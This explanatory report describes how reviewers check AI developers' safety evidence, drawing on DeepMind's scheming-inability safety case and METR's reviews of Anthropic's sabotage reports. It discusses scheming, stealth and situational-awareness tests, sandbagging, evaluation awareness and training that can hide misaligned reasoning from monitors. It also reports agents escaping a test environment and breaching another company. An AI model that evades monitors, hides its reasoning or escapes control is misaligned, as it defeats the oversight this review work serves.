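# Reviewing AI developers' safety evidence: when written records are enough and when questioning or independent testing is needed

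## What does a reviewer receive, and how can it be checked?

A pre-deployment safety review examines an AI system's risks before the developer releases it to customers or uses it inside the company. The developer tests the model, writes up the results and argues that the remaining risk is low enough. Someone else then reads this material and either decides whether deployment should go ahead or advises the person who decides. This reviewer may only read the material, or may also question the company's staff or run independent tests. These options differ widely in cost and in how much confidential material the company has to disclose.

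### Who reviews, and what the developer knows

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, separate three jobs. The developer writes the safety argument, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker acts on the result. The reviewer can be a team inside the company or an outside auditor. The decision-maker can be the company's board or a regulator, and a regulator sometimes both reviews the argument and makes the decision. A gatekeeper is anyone who can allow, delay or refuse a deployment. An outside laboratory that publishes a critical report but cannot delay the release is not a gatekeeper, though a gatekeeper may rely on its findings.

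Kumari reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). A board that doesn't want to rely only on its safety team's account can set up an internal audit department, which checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer might do this.

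All of these reviewers know less than the developer. Expertise is concentrated in the companies, which also learn about a new model before anyone else. Buhl and colleagues add that some of what staff know is tacit and would be hard to share even if they had a duty to do so. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public material usually lacks the precise conditions of a test and any indication of whether its result generalises or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Some of these omissions are legitimate, since a full account of a safeguard would help people who want to defeat it. But the company also wants to release its product, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

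The advantage has limits, because developers do not fully understand the systems they build, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not emerge in controlled testing. So a safety file can mislead even when the people who wrote it are honest. An engineer may remember that the monitoring software was down for a week in March, while the people writing the report never heard of it. A reviewer can learn about that kind of gap by asking questions. But if nobody in the company knows about a danger because nobody ran the test that would have shown it, the reviewer can only find it through new evidence.

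### Evaluation reports, safety cases and risk reports

An evaluation report is a written account of tests run on a model. A good one gives the version tested, the tasks, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts and the scores. The system cards that developers publish at release are evaluation reports. An evaluation report can present results without drawing conclusions from them.

A safety case has to make that argument. Buhl and colleagues define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use under stated conditions, and they divide it into four components:

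- the objectives, meaning the safety requirements that the system has to meet;
- the arguments that the system meets them;
- the evidence for those arguments, which will often include evaluation reports;
- the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds.

The developer must argue that the system is safe, and the system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Under the objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Critics of safety cases in older industries object that these documents create false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

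A risk report starts from a danger, or from a whole company, and gathers whatever is relevant to it. Both outside organisations and AI developers write these reports. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, assessed companies rather than single models in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It combined its own tests with non-public information about how the companies use and monitor AI internally. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, produced a pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025. A gatekeeper therefore has to note who wrote a risk report before deciding how far to rely on it.

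In an invented example of a safety argument, the claim is that a model cannot give a novice meaningful help in growing a dangerous virus. The evidence is an evaluation report in which the model solved 12 of 100 laboratory troubleshooting problems, while practising virologists solved 40 on average. The assumption linking the evidence to the claim is that growing a virus requires troubleshooting, so a model this weak at troubleshooting adds little.

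Each part can fail separately. The score may be wrong. It may be correct but understate what a patient user would get, because the testers gave the model only one attempt and no search tool. Or the score may be sound but the step from it to the conclusion may fail, because a novice could still gain a great deal from help with planning and purchasing. Safety engineers call such a reason for doubt a defeater. Recomputing the score would address a defeater about arithmetic but not the one about planning.

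A sound safety argument can also become outdated. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for a year of improvement in prompting and the software around the model, and for some further training. Once these improvements use up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

### Ways of checking, from reading to work inside the company

Gomez and colleagues sort the information a reviewer can use into four kinds. Policies and organisation charts show what the company intends. Procedures and system documentation show how it has designed its controls. Interviews and incident records show what people actually do. Logs, code and access to the model give direct evidence of how the technology behaves. The methods below are ordered from least to most intrusive, which roughly matches the order of these four kinds.

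A review starts with reading the developer's documents, and a document-only review stops there. A careful reader can find contradictions, undefined terms, tests that do not match the claim, and conclusions stronger than the evidence. But reading alone does not reveal whether the developer does what the documents describe. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies but still left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

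Follow-up questions can bring out facts that the authors omitted because they thought them unimportant or hoped nobody would ask. For example, a reviewer can ask how many attempts the model got, whether the testers excluded any runs, and whether the tested version is the one now up for release. The reviewer can put such points in an assurance checklist, a list of specific assumptions that the developer confirms or denies in writing. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on this method when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. A written answer also commits the company, most of all if it is an attestation, in which the company or one of its officers formally vouches for a fact. However, the company chooses who drafts the answer and has time to polish it.

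Interviews let the reviewer question the people who did the work, not only those who wrote the documents. Staff can describe how a procedure runs under deadline pressure, and two of them may give different accounts of the same event. They can also raise matters that the reviewer did not know to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made this point in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026): "They help you find your blind spots. They tell you what you're missing." How much the reviewer learns depends largely on who picks the interviewees and whether they can speak without a manager in the room.

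Cross-examination is oral questioning of a witness by, or on behalf of, someone who disputes the witness's evidence. Courts and some public inquiries use it. An interviewer may accept a vague answer and move on, but a cross-examiner prepares for vague answers and asks again. Witnesses must reply on the spot without knowing the next question, and each answer limits what they can consistently say next. This can show whether an expert's conclusion still holds given facts the report omitted, and how firmly the expert holds it. However, a confident manner can also make a weak claim persuasive.

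So far, the reviewer has depended on what people write or say. Raw data are the records used to compute the report's figures, such as transcripts of the model's answers, logs and scoring sheets. With them, a reviewer can recalculate a score, inspect the excluded runs, and perhaps discover that a broken tool caused a third of the model's "failures".

But the developer also supplies the records, and some entries could be false. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,500 small classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) and simulated a developer that sometimes reported a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The auditor, itself a small neural network, had to separate the honest responses from the swapped ones. Access to the classifier's internal workings was decisive, and the layers closest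 to the input helped most. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that a log of inputs and outputs is always enough to expose a false entry, but it used toy models, so it does not measure the chance of catching a real company.

Independent testing takes the choice of test away from the developer. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes it as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods to reach a claim about a capability. Such a team can prompt the model harder than the developer did, or look for behaviour that the developer never considered. Its view is still narrow if it only sees a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, lists three things that such testing handles badly:

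- harm from a model's use inside the company, which may begin long before release;
- risks that depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model;
- evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which can make its good behaviour in the test uninformative.

Embedded evaluators are meant to fill those gaps. They are outside assessors with access to some of a developer's staff, systems and records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Embedded evaluators can compare what the company wrote with what its systems recorded at the time, and can follow leads that are not in any document.

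Working at the developer's offices does not guarantee a reviewer any of this. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

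More intrusive access does not always give a reviewer more information. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues asked an auditor to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. The number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals. Such access is also riskier, because the technical material that allows the strongest checks would do the most damage if it leaked. Even the deepest reviews now available require some trust in the company. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and only the highest would rule out material deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

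### Neutral and adversarial questioning

A neutral reviewer has no stake in the result and, with forty other items to cover, will probably accept an explanation once it sounds reasonable. An adversarial questioner, like the opposing party in a lawsuit or a team assigned to break the argument, has a reason to keep looking for faults. The questioner also has a motive to exaggerate small faults and ignore evidence that favours the developer, so a third person needs to judge the findings.

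An auditor with no view on whether a model should be released may still hesitate to offend the company that will award the next contract. To remove that pressure, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to take no payment that depends on their findings and for companies not to retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. These rules protect a neutral reviewer's independence, but they do not appoint anyone to argue against the company.

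A gatekeeper that wants a company's safety case challenged has to assign someone to do it, for example by commissioning a counter-case, which is a critic's structured argument that the safety case fails to justify deployment. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, targets the model, so it can leave the company's written reasoning entirely unchallenged.

### Four claims in one file

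Suppose that a developer asks a gatekeeper to approve a general-purpose model for release to paying customers. The developer and its file are invented. Among several hundred pages, the file contains these claims:

1. The model scored 12 out of 100 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.
2. At no stage did the developer train the model on the content of its written reasoning.
3. No serious incident occurred during three months of internal use.
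4. The risk that remains after all safeguards is acceptable.

The benchmark score comes from a definite method, so another person with the same model and test could try to reproduce it.

The training claim is that the developer did not penalise suspicious reasoning during training. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and monitors read that text for signs of trouble. If the developer had penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might have learned to leave it out, and monitors would be reassured without good reason. The claim covers every stage of training, so a single forgotten experiment that penalised such reasoning would make it false.

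The incident claim is that no serious incidents occurred. Its truth depends on how well the company was watching, whether staff passed on what they saw, and how "serious" is defined. The definition can be narrow. For example, Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported, because the Californian statute requires reports only of incidents involving death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk outside an evaluation.

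The claim about acceptable risk depends on the other three claims and on much else in the file. It also includes a judgement about how much danger is tolerable and for whose benefit, so two reviewers could agree on every fact in the file and still disagree about it.

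## What can outsiders establish from an AI developer's documents alone?

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) identifies gaps in the argument's scope, logic and evidence that would matter to anyone using it to approve a deployment. The reviewers could not find out how DeepMind would have filled those gaps because most of the relevant information was missing from the published documents.

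Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the project for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published material, whereas METR had closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports.

The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety arguments that co-author Robin Bloomfield had helped devise. No second team reviewed the same case by another method, so the exercise cannot show how much of the result came from Assurance 2.0 and how much from six qualified people reading carefully.

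### DeepMind's argument

The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from those its developer intended) needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth is a model's ability to get around oversight. Situational awareness is its ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it runs in. If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

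DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed.

It relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness for the second premise. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, describes some of them. In one stealth test, the model handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by cheating if an overseer does not catch it. In a situational awareness test, the model may have to notice that a swear-word filter is blocking an angry email and switch the filter off in a configuration file.

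Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly, releasing its tests and listing many weaknesses itself. Most public justifications for deploying a model give an outside reader less to examine.

### Checking the scope and the logic

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. The reviewers could already see that the case was incomplete. According to Barrett and colleagues, these first notes contained many of the later findings, and the members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more problems.

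The team then compared DeepMind's main claim with what safety engineers in older industries expect such a claim to specify. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", though in another paper it had described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity and left the exact threshold to society. The team had to choose its own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

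DeepMind also did not make clear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. It also didn't say whether the claim covered the language model alone or the model together with its tools, memory and monitoring software.

The wording of the claim varied too. DeepMind claimed in its diagram that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. In the abstract it wrote that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of doing so, and in the body of the paper it usually limited the claim to harm through scheming. Barrett and colleagues understood the broad version to be intentional rather than a drafting error, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

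For the logical check, two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, listed its defeaters (reasons to doubt it) and then criticised the other's list. DeepMind had already acknowledged at least ten of these, including that its human comparison scores were few and noisy and that an AI can act faster than its overseers. The reviewers added that a model with poor situational awareness might still do harm if its instructions described the company's network or if someone gave it a privileged account. They also noted that a model without much stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight.

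The conclusion follows from the premises, but these two objections cast doubt on the first premise, because a model may not need both abilities to be dangerous. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacked both. Even that would not cover harms that require neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent access to production systems, a colleague approves the agent's faulty change, and customers' services fail.

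Some checks required only the paper and its references. DeepMind labelled the support for its claim about overseen employees "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper. DeepMind also cited research by Ngo and colleagues as evidence that severe harm requires situational awareness. Ngo and colleagues discuss why such awareness matters, but also describe failures that do not depend on it.

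The reviewers offered two counter-examples to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after installing faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both cases show that ordinary controls can miss a damaging change. However, Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both events were also accidents, which makes them weaker evidence about what a model could do deliberately without being caught.

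### From a test result to a claim about deployment

The awareness test results in *Gemini 2.5* let a reader follow one inference from start to finish. DeepMind gave the model 50 attempts at each of eleven tests, and it failed every attempt on eight of them. Its highest success rate was 42%, on a task that required it to change a configuration to give itself more tools.

If a model fails all 50 independent attempts at a test, its true success rate on that test is unlikely to be much above 6%, because a model with a 6% rate would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Lower rates remain quite possible. A model with a 1% success rate would still fail all 50 attempts about 60% of the time, and a company that ran it 10,000 times on similar tasks could expect about 100 successes.

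The next step is to infer from failure on these tests that the model lacks situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the eleven tests were variations on one problem, in which the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without modifying a configuration file. They estimated that the suite contained about three distinct tests. A model might also fail because it handled tools badly or gave up too soon, even if it understood its situation.

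Finally, most of the tests took place in a single session, whereas a deployed model may learn about its surroundings from its instructions, retrieved documents and stored memory. Failing the tests therefore does not show that the model would remain unaware of its surroundings after weeks of use inside a company.

To weigh the evidence, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. As an invented example, suppose a model that lacks the specific behaviours being tested would fail 95% of the time, and a model that has them would fail 20% of the time. Failure is then almost five times as likely if the narrow claim that the model lacks these behaviours is true. A reader who started at even odds should move to about 83% confidence in that claim after seeing a failure.

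The same test failures are weaker evidence for the broad claim that the deployed system lacks basic situational awareness. A system that had it might still fail these tests 60% of the time, because the tests cover so little of what it could learn in use. A reader who began at even odds would end up only about 61% confident in the claim.

Barrett and colleagues gave their judgements in words rather than probabilities, because probabilities would be highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that current models do not reliably show the behaviours in the awareness tests, and weak support for the broad claim about deployment. The two reviewers who did this work said it forced them to examine the evidence from several angles, but that the ratings themselves were not directly useful.

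On stealth, the reviewers again found moderate support for a claim about the tests and weak support for one about deployment. Two of the five tests mattered most. In one, the model had to hide the traces of its actions, and in the other it had to get prohibited content past a monitoring program. On two of the other tests, the model succeeded in about 44% and 35% of attempts, which was similar to human performance, according to *Gemini 2.5*.

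### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, each directed at a part of the argument that DeepMind could not do without.

One counter-case is using test results to prove that an ability is absent. DeepMind acknowledged that a model might sandbag (deliberately underperform) but took no steps to rule this out. Barrett and colleagues add that engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm. Outside testing alone cannot establish a figure that low, because by the arithmetic used above it would take about three billion trials without a failure. This objection would apply to almost any safety case that relied on behavioural tests alone, so it is little help in judging whether DeepMind's tests were better or worse than those of other developers.

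Another objection concerns the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who would review the model's work, who could stop it or how quickly. An AI system can produce more than people can realistically check, and reviewers may become tired or trust it too much. DeepMind's own results somewhat support this objection. In one test, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

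The remaining objection is that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation that builds and changes it. Aviation and nuclear companies, for example, also have to control changes and show that staff are competent. *Gemini 2.5* illustrates the concern about changes. DeepMind ran the stealth and awareness tests on a preview version labelled 03-25, outside testers used version 05-06, and the paper extends its safety conclusion to version 06-17. Readers can see from the labels that the versions differ, but not how much the model changed.

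The counter-cases argue only that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is easier to show than that the model will cause severe harm. A gatekeeper could reasonably apply this lower standard, since a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it should hear the developer's reply before deciding. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they took from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to counter developers' bias towards their own conclusions. They see counter-cases as a good basis for an exchange with the developer, but their project covered only one round.

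### Questions that the documents left open

After four person-months, the reviewers still did not know:

- whether DeepMind had carried out hazard analyses that it did not publish;
- what human oversight applied to the model inside the company;
- which teams would use the model, and with what access to other systems;
- whether DeepMind had used the safety case in its decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro.

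The public record was ambiguous about whether the safety case influenced the deployment decision. DeepMind cited the safety case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that it played some part. But in a later version of its safety framework, the company described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. DeepMind could have resolved all four points by answering questions or sharing internal files. It was also unclear whether the model had deliberately underperformed, but DeepMind's staff might not know that either.

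The review also took more work because of the missing information. The team had no description of the deployed system, so it wrote one with eleven components, including the model, its memory, its tools and its human reviewers. The team thought DeepMind's tests had examined only the model. It also had to work out how harm might occur and how serious it would be. Barrett and colleagues think that, with close contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analyses before spending more time on it. This is plausible, because they could see on first reading that the case was incomplete. They still recommend that reviewers do some of this analysis independently, so that the developer's list of dangers does not limit their own.

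The reviewers judged the paper by the standards for a deployment decision, although it may have been intended as research. Their findings therefore mean that the paper alone would not justify deploying the model, but DeepMind's actual decision may still have been sound, because the company may have relied on evidence that the reviewers never saw. Barrett and colleagues also describe the gaps as typical of the field.

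### Making evaluation reports checkable

Outsiders can review a developer's safety report only once the developer publishes it. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a published safety report, as Fortune (2025) noted at the time. When a developer does publish a report, its value to a reviewer depends on how much detail it contains about the tests.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* to supply that detail, consulting 23 experts, including some from AI companies. The first version is for benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Under its 28 criteria, developers should report details such as the exact model version, the number of questions, the grading method, the uncertainty in the scores and the human results used for comparison. They should also state what evidence would have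 changed their conclusion.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the standard to assess reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and all three then discussed the scores. They also invited the companies to challenge the results.

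| Model report | Criteria at least partly met, for its best-documented test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria did not apply to every test. None of the three companies gave an example question, a full account of how testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, or specific conditions that would have overturned its conclusions. Without those details, a reader can't judge whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because the testers failed to draw it out.

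Omissions in a developer's report can change what readers conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress, but it had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's creators recommend a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When they later ran it, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not its likely effect on the comparison. In the Gemini report, DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the rest, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

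The audit covers only three reports, all for models that their developers have since replaced. Its authors helped write STREAM, and they accept that others might score the same reports differently. It is unclear whether reporting is improving. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports had become more detailed, while Brundage and colleagues cite analyses that found that the quality of public reporting on outside audits had declined. Brundage and colleagues add that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms.

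Other proposals would help readers interpret a score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that almost every evaluation include a confidence interval, a range that reflects how much the score might change with a different set of similar questions. For a score of 83 out of 100, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. A similar calculation gives the invented virus-troubleshooting score of 12 out of 100 an interval of about 7% to 20%, still well below the virologists' average of 40%.

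*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format that shows missing information next to the published score. The format separates the details needed to repeat a test from the information needed to interpret it, such as the test's purpose and known limitations. It also flags when two reports give noticeably different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. The flag uses a single threshold and ignores random variation, so it is a reason for a reviewer to ask about the difference but doesn't prove that either score is wrong.

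A complete report can still describe a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation or the conclusions drawn from it. A developer could meet every criterion and still use eleven tests that mostly measure the same skill. Full reporting would make this overlap easier to notice, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether the tests supported the claim.

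Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as test questions about making weapons. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give these to an independent third party, for example a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. Barrett and colleagues want developers to disclose that unpublished evidence exists and explain its role in the argument. Public readers then know what is missing, but have to trust the judgement of whoever saw it.

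## What have follow-up questions and staff interviews added?

METR had much closer contact with Anthropic in 2025 than DeepMind's reviewers had with DeepMind. It was reviewing Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR agreed after two months of questions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how those questions changed Anthropic's report.

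Both models were already in use, and Anthropic (2025) stated that its safety policy did not yet require this kind of report. The company therefore had less reason to hide bad news than a developer waiting for permission to launch.

### From the first draft to the five follow-up topics

On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft, marked to show what it planned to cut before publication. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also gave the team a draft critique by its internal reviewers, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below a capability threshold in its safety policy. It allowed METR to speak to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

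METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on, and asked for a brief explanation of each answer. The assumptions included these:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant capability.
- Training had not directly penalised the model for writing down reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour.
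- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform during training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it.
- METR had enough access to draw out performance close to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.

A reader can rarely settle such points from a report, because reports seldom list everything that did not happen. METR also worded the item on underperformance carefully. It asked about monitoring, so Anthropic could not confirm the assumption merely because nobody had looked.

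METR had already used a checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test and monitoring results were not misleading. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much confidence the answers deserved. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the public version of the GPT-5 evaluation left out some details and specific wording of the checklist, and METR could not publish Anthropic's answers either. METR continued the practice in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it received updated answers to key claims from a later questionnaire (METR, 2026).

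After reading Anthropic's draft and its checklist answers, METR asked for more detail on five topics. Anthropic replied partly in writing and partly in calls.

| Topic | What METR received |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the programs that monitor the model | Further evidence |
| A "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model, and what Anthropic did about it | Further evidence |
| Growth in computing power between models | Some details of the method, then more on request |
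| Training pressure on the model's written reasoning | A correction to an earlier answer |
| Whistleblowing about the report or the documents behind it | A statement that Anthropic had received no relevant reports of non-compliance with its safety policy |

METR also considered testing the monitoring programs on its own collection of model misbehaviour. It dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the examples did not closely match the behaviour the programs were meant to detect.

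### The corrected answer about training

In its checklist response, Anthropic called the training pressure on the model's written reasoning negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and then revised parts of the report. METR later said that its questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might affect monitoring.

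In the final report, Anthropic acknowledged that training had probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It had moved away from this kind of pressure in two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

The correction matters because such pressure makes clean reasoning, with no sign of trouble, weaker evidence that a model is harmless. Suppose, as an invented example, that a harmless model produces clean reasoning 95% of the time and a model with harmful aims does so 10% of the time. A reader who started at even odds and then saw clean reasoning could be about 90% confident that the model was harmless. If training had taught the harmful model to leave its aims out, so that its reasoning looked clean 70% of the time, the reader could be only about 58% confident.

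Anthropic's argument relied on this kind of evidence. All three of Anthropic's tests of the model's ability to carry out sabotage involved monitoring its reasoning in some form. Anthropic thought that a model would find it hard to distort the results without reasoning about it in writing. METR was less sure, and the admission about training added to its doubts.

An outside reader could not have found this error, because it concerned the company's training process. The checklist alone did not expose it either, because the written answer to METR's precise question was reassuring but wrong, though nothing suggests that anyone meant to deceive. The second request prompted Anthropic to investigate.

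That investigation succeeded because Anthropic had evidence to find, but staff may not know about other mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that Anthropic disclosed in a later risk update for its Mythos model. The error exposed about 8% of the model's reasoning texts to the reward function, which scores a model's output during training. It went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

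### Interviews as a check on written answers

METR also asked to hold structured interviews with Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to check whether those answers matched what staff believed. Employees who have read the official answers may repeat them, which could hide discrepancies.

Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge. METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately and interview them one to one, so Anthropic did not control who took part.

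METR had interviewed only one employee when it published the review, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's account and the checklist. This is weak evidence that the checklist is accurate, since one employee is unlikely to know about every subject on it. If one in five suitable employees knew a fact that contradicted an answer, an interview with one of them chosen at random would miss the contradiction 80% of the time, and ten such interviews would miss it about 11% of the time. The review shows that a developer can agree to staff interviews, but it provides little evidence about how many errors they would catch.

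METR had also asked Anthropic to let employees read the checklist answers, so that they could check what the company had told METR. This gives many more people a chance to spot a mistake but leaves fewer who can give an independent account. A reviewer who wants both checks could interview employees before the company circulates its answers.

### Fewer issues, and some unverified claims

METR sorted its objections by severity. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue created real uncertainty about a claim but did not change the main conclusion, and a critical issue would probably have changed it. METR found no critical issues in the final 2025 report.

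An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 had disappeared. Anthropic said that its edits after August focused on clarifying the existing situation and not on adding safeguards, so the drop does not mean that the model had become safer.

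The three significant issues that remained were:

- The model might conceal misaligned goals without first reasoning about it in writing.
- Evaluation awareness might have affected Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour more than the company allowed.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as tampering with safety research.

More information from Anthropic might resolve the issue about difficulty. The other two issues concern what the model can do, which Anthropic's staff might not know either.

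METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, the amount of computing power that a model's performance would have required if training methods had stayed the same. Anthropic used similarity to earlier models as evidence of safety, so a much larger jump in effective compute than it reported would have weakened its case. Anthropic explained its method and said whether the model's final score on a coding benchmark matched earlier projections, but METR could only assess whether this explanation made sense.

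METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many claims. It expected verification to become more important and did not think its current practices would withstand a developer trying to game the review.

### Two further reviews in 2026

Anthropic shared a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 with METR on 11 February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes using a chat channel and comments on the draft to ask about more than two dozen points, but doesn't mention any staff interviews. METR sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February, received a revised report on 3 March and finished an updated review the next day.

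Some answers settled an objection quickly. Anthropic had written that it distrusted the results of one sabotage test because it had not managed to draw out the model's full ability, but it had not given the score. METR asked for the score, learned that performance was low, and dropped the issue.

Other answers only partly resolved an objection. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might encourage a model to seek power. METR thought the report contained too little information about the scan and recorded this as a significant issue. Anthropic then disclosed in correspondence that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those. METR downgraded the issue to minor.

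Some answers weakened Anthropic's case. Anthropic told METR that another sabotage test had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4.6 was probably safe because it resembled Opus 4.5. After learning more about the differences in scale and training, and seeing its own test results, METR decided it could not draw strong reassurance from the comparison with Opus 4.5.

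After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed eight issues, two significant and six minor. Seven of them concerned Anthropic's reasoning, such as an unexplained statement. METR also removed a ninth issue that correspondence had already resolved, and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals.

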